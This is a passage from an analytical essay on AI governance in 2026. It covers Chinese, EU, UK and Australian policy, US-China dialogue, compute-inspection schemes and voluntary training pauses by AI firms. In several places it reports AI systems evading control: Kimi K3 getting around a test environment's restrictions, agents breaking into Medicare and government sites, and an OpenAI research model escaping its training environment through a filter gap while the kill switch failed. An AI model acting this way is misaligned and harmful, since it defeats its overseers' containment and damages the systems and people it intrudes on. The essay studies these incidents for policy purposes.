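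A national standards committee, TC260, wrote the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the internet regulator's guidance. TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction escape human foresight and control. But the frameworks are guidance and set no penalties for companies that ignore them.

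A more prominent warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Real-World Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

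*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A more sceptical reading in the same post is that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. According to the post, some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

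The essay supports both readings. The warning is a single sentence in a long discussion of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, inequality between countries and American export controls. Qing Yuan calls for human control, warning systems and firm red lines, but also for room for industry to experiment, and never asks anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief.

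Still, the passage was deliberate. The journal's website republished it on 27 November in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), an extract that covered the problems but left out the remedies. Officials and researchers who worry about losing control of AI can now cite a Party journal, which should make the subject safer to raise. The essay is therefore good evidence that recognition of the risk has spread beyond the technical regulators. It doesn't show that Xi Jinping shares the fear of extinction, or that any ministry has orders to act on it.

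Other senior officials have different priorities. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). He did not mention human extinction (Thorbecke, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, 2026). His main worry was that people would use AI to damage social stability, and his second was cyber threats.

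Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. Fear of losing that control could help with strategic risk, since it gives the Party a reason not to let machines take over. But it could also lead regulators to spend most of their effort on speech, as they have with chatbots.

### Leading the race and avoiding its dangers

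China wants to lead in AI and keep it under human control. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). A 2025 plan aims to deploy AI applications across 90% of large parts of the economy within five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In July 2026 Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily (Xinhua, *The Dialectic of AI Development and Governance*, 2026). TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in the same framework where it warns of losing control of AI.

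A government can sincerely hold both aims, and the two are compatible as long as safety measures require little sacrifice. How governments handle two issues will show which aim they put first when the aims conflict.

Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, proudly describes three Chinese companies that have made their best models downloadable by publishing the full weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. This has helped China narrow the American lead. Beijing could require a long safety test before publication, while it can still stop a dangerous model. That restraint would be a sacrifice, because free models are among China's best ways of winning users abroad.

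The other is self-improvement. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which sounds much like the trend that worries TC260. If regulators made Zhipu prove, before training such a model, that people could still control it, the warnings would have changed policy.

Beijing has so far rejected American calls to slow down. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed pacing AI development in September, the Chinese foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that official criticism focused mostly on how Amodei wrote about China, including his request for tighter chip controls. The wider Chinese policy community doubted his motives and whether the plan could work, but some influential members privately expressed interest in pacing. Similar calls in June and July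 had provoked no official attack. This suggests that Chinese officials might consider a proposal that didn't also aim to keep China behind, though private conversations are weak evidence of what the leadership would accept.

Chinese policy may also depend on how confident Beijing is in the country's technology and economy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the balance between control and growth shifts with that confidence. If confidence makes Beijing more willing to regulate, the new rules of 2026 may partly reflect the success of Chinese AI models. American efforts to hold China back could then make Chinese policy less cautious, much as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model predicts for a capable state that falls behind a hostile rival.

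China is also trying to write rules for others. It has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 cover general matters such as data governance and security. Such standards help Chinese firms sell abroad and may make products safer, but most have little to do with strategic risk.

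### What Europe requires, and what it postponed

The EU's AI Act has gone furthest in regulating frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then:

1. notify the European Commission;
2. test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
3. assess and reduce the systemic risks;
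4. report serious incidents;
5. protect the model against theft and tampering.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign it promise to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to go ahead if a model exceeds that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

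These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order developers to withdraw them. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €40 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

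The Act would have helped with some of the problems of 2026, but perhaps not all. The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, whereas Australia waited roughly three months to hear about the Medicare intrusion. But the duties depend on a developer placing a model on the European market, so it is less clear how they apply to an agent that escapes while the company is testing an unreleased model. China's filing rules have a similar gap. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it can do little about a decisive military advantage or a preventive attack.

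European governments have loosened other parts of their AI policy to help their companies compete. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. That November it proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

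The delay did not change the main duties for frontier models. Job applicants have lost some protection against biased hiring software, but developers must still assess whether their models could help someone make a pathogen. The EU has therefore kept most of its response to strategic risk so far, even while retreating elsewhere. Maintaining that response will be harder if the Commission has to fine or block an American company while Washington is threatening trade retaliation.

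### Britain measures, Australia reacts

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and Australia, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its technical experts test frontier models, often before release, using access that developers provide voluntarily.

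Its tests can reveal things that a developer's own tests miss. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment that the institute had built, according to the Straits Times article. Because the environment was artificial, the result shows that the model could evade some controls, not that it would escape from a well-defended company. But Moonshot had launched the model in July and has let anyone download it, so the institute could only have warned people even if it had found something much worse.

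The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government had not passed a law to do so. Britain therefore has fewer powers than the EU to act on the risks, although it has better evidence about them than most governments. Its findings make a difference only if someone else acts on them, for example if a developer fixes a flaw or a foreign regulator blocks a release.

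Australia's policy has changed direction more often. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. It dropped the proposal in December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws and a new safety institute. Then it learned of the Medicare breach, and by November 2026 it was planning a crackdown, Information Age reported.

The Medicare breach fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event better than the attack on Hugging Face does, because it happened to one country's public health system and voters could easily imagine their own records at risk. It also exposed a specific problem that a law could fix. Australia's rules on reporting data breaches mainly bind the organisation that holds the data, which may not know that anyone has broken in. A law could require the AI developer, which is more likely to know, to report the breach. If Australia passes one, it will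 have moved quite quickly from abandoning guardrails to adopting binding rules because of a warning shot, but so far it has only planned a crackdown.

### Do governments outside the race respond more readily?

In the two-state game, a country that can't win gets little from either side's victory but still suffers in a disaster, so it should want both racers to hold back. It also gives up less by holding back itself, because it has no leading developer to slow down.

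The European record fits this, even where it seems not to. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and asked for self-regulation. France and Germany each had a promising young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Even the hope of having a leading AI company was apparently enough to make governments worry about falling behind. The three countries lost most of that argument, but their opposition suggests that the EU might never have passed its rules on frontier models if OpenAI had been based there.

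Britain and Australia show that staying out of the race doesn't guarantee a strong response. Both have few frontier developers to protect, yet both have put off binding rules, likely in part because they are competing for data-centre investment, jobs and early access to American models. A small country may worry that if it regulates first, companies will go elsewhere.

### Can outsiders change the race?

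Suppose other countries could penalize any state that raced. In the version of the game where the risk is 10% with one racer and 20% with two, racing beats holding back by 30 points whatever the rival does, so a penalty of more than 30 would make restraint the best choice for both. If the risks are 30% and 40%, a penalty of more than 20 is enough. Racers who already think the race is dangerous can therefore be deterred with a smaller penalty, but even 20 points is a fifth of the value of winning. Other countries could plausibly impose fines that large if the prize is a share of the software market, but not if it is military dominance.

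The EU's best source of influence is access to its market. A company that has to assess the risk of losing control of its AI for European customers may as well use the same assessment at home, so European law can change how companies in California behave without an American statute. But companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta has done with some models that handle images. A developer that uses its most valuable model only internally would lose little by staying out of the European market.

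Some outsiders control supplies that the racers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Withholding either would slow the whole race. But so far the Netherlands has restricted sales to China, partly at Washington's request, which helps the United States get ahead. Taiwan relies on American military support, so it is very unlikely to cut off American companies for the sake of safety.

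Smaller states can also act through international bodies. According to Qing Yuan, China promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026, as an answer to demands from developing countries. Competition for members gives those countries some influence over both powers, since each wants others to adopt its technology and standards. In return, they could ask for incident reports or independent tests, but they may well prefer computing power and training, which would help them sooner.

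The United Nations could influence what governments believe about AI. In 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to Caixin Global's *Humanity's Fate Can't Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025). The panel assesses evidence but does not recommend policies. It has no right to inspect laboratories or demand access to models, so it relies on what developers, governments and other researchers share.

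That could still matter, because restraint in the two-state game depends on both governments seeing the danger. A panel with both American and Chinese members might bring the two sides' estimates closer together, and it could give governments without their own testers better evidence than company announcements. But any effect on policy may be slow. Governments created a similar panel on climate change in 1988, nine years before they agreed on the first binding targets. The new panel also lacks the support of the United States, which voted against its members when the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

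## Can rivals agree on limits while they race?

Other countries can put some pressure on the United States and China, but a limit on frontier models would have little effect unless both accepted it. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents. An American official also said the two presidents wanted humans involved in major military action, but none of this limited what either country could build.

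### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that arm at the same pace often spend heavily and end up no safer. They could save the money by agreeing to stop, but they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that a state won't sign an agreement unless it can see enough of its rival's forces to catch cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. For example, a list of a country's missile silos helps a rival check whether the country has kept its promise, but it also gives the rival the locations of targets.

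One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To find out whether Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, United Nations inspectors had to investigate the security services that handled concealment. Those services also protected him from coups, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on them. He had already destroyed most of his banned weapons, but he still obstructed the inspectors.

The two-state game can show when a deal is possible. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if one state races and 20% if both do. Each state then gets 50 if both hold back, 20 if both race, and 80 if it races alone. These figures are invented. Now suppose the states agree to hold back, and a state that catches the other cheating starts racing too. If inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a cheat, cheating is worth 80(1 − *d*) + 20*d*, or 80 − 60*d*, which is less than 50 only if *d* is above one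 half. Inspection also exposes secrets, which makes the deal worth less to each state. Without a deal both states race and get 20, so each will accept a loss of up to 30 from inspection.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Loss from exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 20% | 2 | Cheating pays |
| Limited visits | 60% | 15 | The deal holds |
| Full access | 95% | 40 | Both states prefer to race |

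If limited inspections caught only 40% of violations, no deal would work, even though both states would rather hold back. Coe and Vaynman think this is the usual situation.

Limits are easier to agree on when both governments think the race is more dangerous. If the risks are 30% and 40%, racing alone is worth only 40, so a state has no reason to cheat on a partner that is holding back. Racing together is worth −10, and to avoid this each state would accept a loss of up to 60 from exposure. Governments that recognise the danger can therefore rely on weaker inspections and would more readily accept intrusive ones.

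Inspection isn't always the obstacle, though. No inspection scheme would have changed Stalin's mind in 1946.

### What could inspectors check?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the number of calculations used to train any AI model. Each would need to know where the other's advanced chips were, whether they were running and what they were computing. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that algorithms and data are easy to copy, share and steal. Chips are physical objects with several chokepoints in their supply chain, so computing power is the easiest of the three to monitor.

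| What to check | How | What it would expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register them at the factory and count them on site | A country's total computing power, including its army's share | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the register began |
| Data centres | Satellite photographs, then visits | Layout and defences, which would help an attacker | Small or underground sites |
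| Power use | Meters, or heat that satellites can detect | How hard a country is working its machines, and weak points in its grid | What the machines are computing |
| Training runs | Records from the chips | Training methods, data and perhaps the model itself | Training on unregistered chips |

The first three checks are the least intrusive. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so it is hard to hide from a satellite. But these checks only show that a country could break the rule, because the same chips, building and power supply can train a forbidden model or run a chatbot for hospitals.

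Only the fourth check shows whether a country has broken the rule. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes how it might work:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps records that explain how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors pick some chips, collect the snapshots and test whether the records could have produced them.
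4. Other inspectors track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large unregistered stock.

The checks would have to run all the time, because a yearly inspection would almost certainly miss a large training run. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, working at 40% of their top speed, could do 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about three days.

Continuous access to training records would expose a great deal. A finished model is a file, and a spy who copied it would have what the developer had spent billions to make. Military uses are even more sensitive. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager observe that a cyber weapon loses its value once the other side knows about it, whereas explosives can be counted without reducing their number. If an American model had found a hundred flaws in Chinese software, an inspector who saw them could tell Beijing what to repair.

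Inspectors can sometimes learn whether a state is cheating without learning much else. Under the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could X-ray part of a missile on its way out to check that it was not a banned type, but they could not go into the factory. The equivalent for AI might be a sealed computer inside the data centre that reruns a small, random part of the training and shows inspectors only whether the result matches the developer's records.

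Both governments would have to trust the sealed computer, which could be difficult if one side's companies designed its chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether a chip the company sold in China had a back door. The two countries could build the computer together, but they would probably need years of testing before either relied on it.

A limit on training would also weaken over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so the limit would have to fall. The inspectors in Votkinsk had a simpler job, because the amount of metal needed to build the same missile was not falling sharply. A training limit would not stop anyone from using existing models, including to do AI research.

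Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that technology can solve all of this. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly monitors regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. The missile treaty shows that great powers will accept some inspectors, but those inspectors dealt with a few hundred known sites and a weapon that both sides had decided they could do without.

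### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China reached their first understanding about military AI in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media reported that the two countries had never agreed on this before and that China had resisted making a public declaration. Both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. Two months earlier, China had refused to sign a non-binding declaration on the same subject at a summit in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

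The understanding required little of either president, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. It also did not address what AI may do before the decision. A system could detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, and a president with only a few minutes to choose could approve whatever it proposed. Neither government can check what the other does, because an inspector would have to examine the other's nuclear command system, and few secrets are more dangerous to expose.

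Trump and Xi discussed AI more generally when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments (Malay Mail, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had already announced the dialogue, said it would focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, according to Semafor. Semafor also found that American opinion on the talks did not divide neatly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details.

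On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Berkowitz reports that Bessent tried to set up a channel for incidents during the talks before the September summit. So the first discussion was handled by officials who were also bargaining over tariffs. This probably made it easier to arrange, but trade negotiators may not be the best people to discuss how a model escaped from a test.

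Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and to create the channel. The White House announced this late on 25 September, and China confirmed it the next day in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) printed the two official wordings together. They are almost the same, though the Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) adds that in China's account Xi also offered to work with the United States to prevent the misuse of AI.

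Nobody has publicly defined an "incident". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, but the White House left that criterion out of its announcement. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) says neither government has explained who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

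That danger is realistic. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test. Beijing would probably suspect American intelligence, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation, much as the Cold War hotline could have done. But Washington would need to know about the break-in first, and no federal AI law or provision of the September accord requires developers to tell the government about one. The channel would work much better if both countries required developers to report incidents quickly.

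On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next discussions to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not mention those subjects. A week later the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange.

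Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. China has not clearly denied Bessent's version, and the two accounts are compatible. Still, the evidence for a shared military rule is one American official's description of a conversation. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the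 agreement would work.

It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the exchange due in November. Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue, but neither government seems to have announced a separate expert session by early December.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report suggests that the main unresolved issues will be tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. A wider agreement on AI is unlikely there, since Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two leaders might realistically set a date for the next exchange or agree on a definition of "incident".

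### What would the human-involvement norm forbid?

Bessent's descriptions of the Shenzhen understanding became much narrower. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

| Situation | "Any military decisions" | "No major military operation" |
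|---|---|---|
| An AI system orders a nuclear strike on its own | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A commander sends out drones that choose their own targets | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed, because a human launched the operation |
| A ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles | Forbidden on a literal reading | Allowed |
| An officer approves an AI system's list of 1,000 targets without checking it | Allowed | Allowed |
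| A company's agents break into a foreign network during a test | Not covered | Not covered |

Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Neither navy is likely to give them up, so the broad version can't be taken literally. The narrow version would forbid very little that an army currently wants to do, since few generals want a machine to start a war on its own.

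The gap is largest for the officer with 1,000 targets. Reviewing them all in 24 hours, without sleeping, would leave 86 seconds for each. That might be enough time to recognise a tank in a field, but not to discover that a building on an old map is now a school.

In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but the company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

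A useful rule would therefore have to define human involvement. It might require an officer to see the evidence for each target, have enough time to reject it and take legal responsibility for the choice. Armies could adopt such rules on their own, without inspections, and would have some reason to follow them, since commanders don't want to bomb schools or their own troops. But a rival could not easily tell whether an officer had thought about a target or just clicked a button. In a war, each side might also fear that careful review would slow it down.

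Vague norms can become stronger. The norm against using nuclear weapons had no precise text in the 1950s, but later officials treated it as much more binding. The Shenzhen understanding could give officers in both countries an argument against handing more decisions to machines. Its prospects would be better if the same governments supported it elsewhere, but in the same month the United States and Russia blocked binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

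### How much do the leaders want limits?

On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on the subject, and he opposed working with China on the technology because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he had repeated this position by early October.

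His remark about opening up is close to Coe and Vaynman's argument. Inspection exposes more valuable information in the country with more to hide, so the leader may lose more from a deal than the country behind it. This is a reasonable objection to sharing model weights or training methods, but a poor one to swapping accident reports or comparing safety tests, which can reveal much less. Bessent seems to see the difference, because he wanted to exchange testing methods while keeping the American lead.

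Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, objects to international control itself. After the September summit he wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. A treaty between two countries doesn't have to create a global authority, and the Cold War missile treaties didn't. So his position rules out something like the Baruch Plan more clearly than it rules out a bilateral limit.

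Chinese officials sound keener. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The *Qiushi* essay suggests that at least some people in the Party take loss of control seriously. But a country that is behind can recommend common rules more easily, since they may restrain the leader first. Beijing has not publicly proposed a numerical limit or offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. As in 1946, a reasonable-sounding proposal may be an opening offer or just publicity, and asking for details would help to show which.

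Both governments have kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He insisted that the competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. That is plausible if the rule is as narrow as his last version, because neither side would give up an advantage by following it.

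### Stronger proposals

Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, proposes that the two countries start by promising not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers this as an alternative to deterrence by sabotage, in which each country threatens to wreck the other's most advanced AI project. His plan has four parts:

- public promises of restraint, and cooperation on dangers that both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons;
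- better intelligence about the other side's progress and about signs of lost control;
- enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind;
- resilience, including better cybersecurity and data centres that are harder to destroy.

Mazarr's plan needs little inspection, because a country will notice an attack on its data centres. The plan follows from his view that superintelligence will emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so neither country will face a single moment when it must strike or submit. He thinks officials in both countries currently see the race this way, but admits that promises alone would not remove their fears.

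His plan would reduce the risk of preventive war, but it would not slow the race. Both countries would keep investing, and a company could still lose control of a model without any foreign attack. The second part might also worry the rival, since intelligence about data centres would help someone plan to bomb them. If AI quickly automates AI research, the small steps could come so close together that leaders experience them as one large one.

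Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager consider a non-proliferation regime with norms of use, which they call NPT+. The leading countries would keep developing advanced AI but cooperate to stop others from getting it and agree on rules for their own use. The researchers call this the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for a powerful military technology. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of such a technology when they lacked a ready substitute. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he could do so because the United States still had nuclear ones.

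American and Chinese diplomacy is already moving slightly in this direction. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists, and the Shenzhen understanding is a norm of use. Non-proliferation would also expose the two leading countries less to each other, because most inspections would happen in other countries. The hardest problem is that Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models, while American companies that keep their models private would give up much less. Washington might need to offer something in return, such as easier access to chips, which would weaken its lead.

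Such a regime would also leave the most dangerous projects unrestricted. It could keep a small group from getting a model that can design pathogens, but it would not stop the United States or China from losing control of a more capable model. Smaller countries could fairly complain, as they have about nuclear weapons, that powerful countries were making rules for everyone else.

The researchers discuss two further options. Verified caps on development would address more of the risks but need intrusive monitoring. An international monopoly would put one body in control of the most advanced AI, so inspectors would only have to check whether anyone else was building it, much as in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for uranium. However, governments would have to give up some sovereignty. The researchers conclude that it is too early to know which approach is most feasible.

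Some campaigners want a treaty that stops superintelligence altogether. Researchers at MIRI published a draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. It would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, so that people could not use better algorithms to get around the limit.

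Simple arithmetic shows why these thresholds are so low. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, while a data centre with 100,000 of them would take seven hours. A treaty that left large data centres unmonitored would therefore give its members very little time to react to a violation.

The MIRI draft is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses the danger of both racers losing control. It is also by far the most intrusive. Inspectors would have to monitor thousands of ordinary businesses and universities as well as the leading laboratories, and governments would have to police some kinds of research. States would accept this only if they thought the risk was very high. If racing alone carried a 75% chance of disaster, restraint would be each state's best choice in the two-state game whatever its rival did,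 and each would tolerate almost any inspection. The same treaty would seem wildly excessive if the chance were 10%. Governments are therefore unlikely to sign it until they come to see the danger as much greater, however good the inspection methods become.

A smaller agreement could help change their minds. If American and Chinese experts compared tests of the same model, they might find out whether they disagree about the danger or only about what to do. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who similarly suggests that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. These exchanges would also give the two governments practice at sharing evidence while protecting secrets, which any serious inspection scheme would require.

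### How likely is a binding agreement?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as an agreement. The United States and China have already reached an agreement on AI. A more useful question is whether, by a given date, they will have a binding agreement in force that limits how either country trains or deploys frontier models. A stricter question is whether an inspector from one country will also have completed a visit to the other.

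The nuclear race gives a crude starting point for both. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the two superpowers took 14 years to reach a binding limit and 39 years to begin inspections at missile sites. Those waits imply annual chances of about 7% and 2.6%.

| Question, as of early December 2026 | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limit on frontier models in force | 14% | 36% |
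| Binding limit and at least one completed inspection | 5% | 14% |

One historical case can't support precise forecasts, and these figures assume that the chance is the same every year. The estimates for 2028 are probably too high, because Trump will be president until January 2029 and has rejected both limits and openness. A more realistic chance by then is perhaps 5% for a binding limit and 1% for one with an inspection. A severe incident could raise those chances quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the test ban, but negotiators would still have to agree on what to count and how.

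The estimates for 2032 are harder to adjust. A new American president might want a deal, but AI will probably be worth more commercially, more countries may be able to build frontier models, and many more chips will be in places that no register covers.

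## Can competing firms slow down without the state?

The United States and China are unlikely to agree on binding limits before 2029, so any earlier restraint may have to come from the companies that build frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back voluntarily in 2026. Forecasters estimate that Anthropic's steps gained days or weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

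### Why it is hard for one firm to stop

Unlike states, firms have a government above them. If Congress made every American developer wait six weeks before its next big training run, their order in the race would stay the same. But a company that waits alone falls six weeks behind its rivals. Its customers can move to a better model, and its investors may object to paying for idle chips. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down.

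Investors press hardest on a company that is behind. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it wasn't catching up with Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have more freedom because they kept just over half the votes on most matters when the company went public, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

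A national law would not bind Chinese developers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could still slow down, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, extra chips work like extra researchers. He considers how this could go wrong, for instance if export controls fail. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing frontier AI development in the United States would slow China too, since the models Chinese companies could steal or learn from would be less capable.

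### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on its newest models meant for release. Liu reports that some of this work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

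A second pause followed in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it to agents behaving unexpectedly on government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself links the pause to a separate event on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in a network filter and the kill switch failed.

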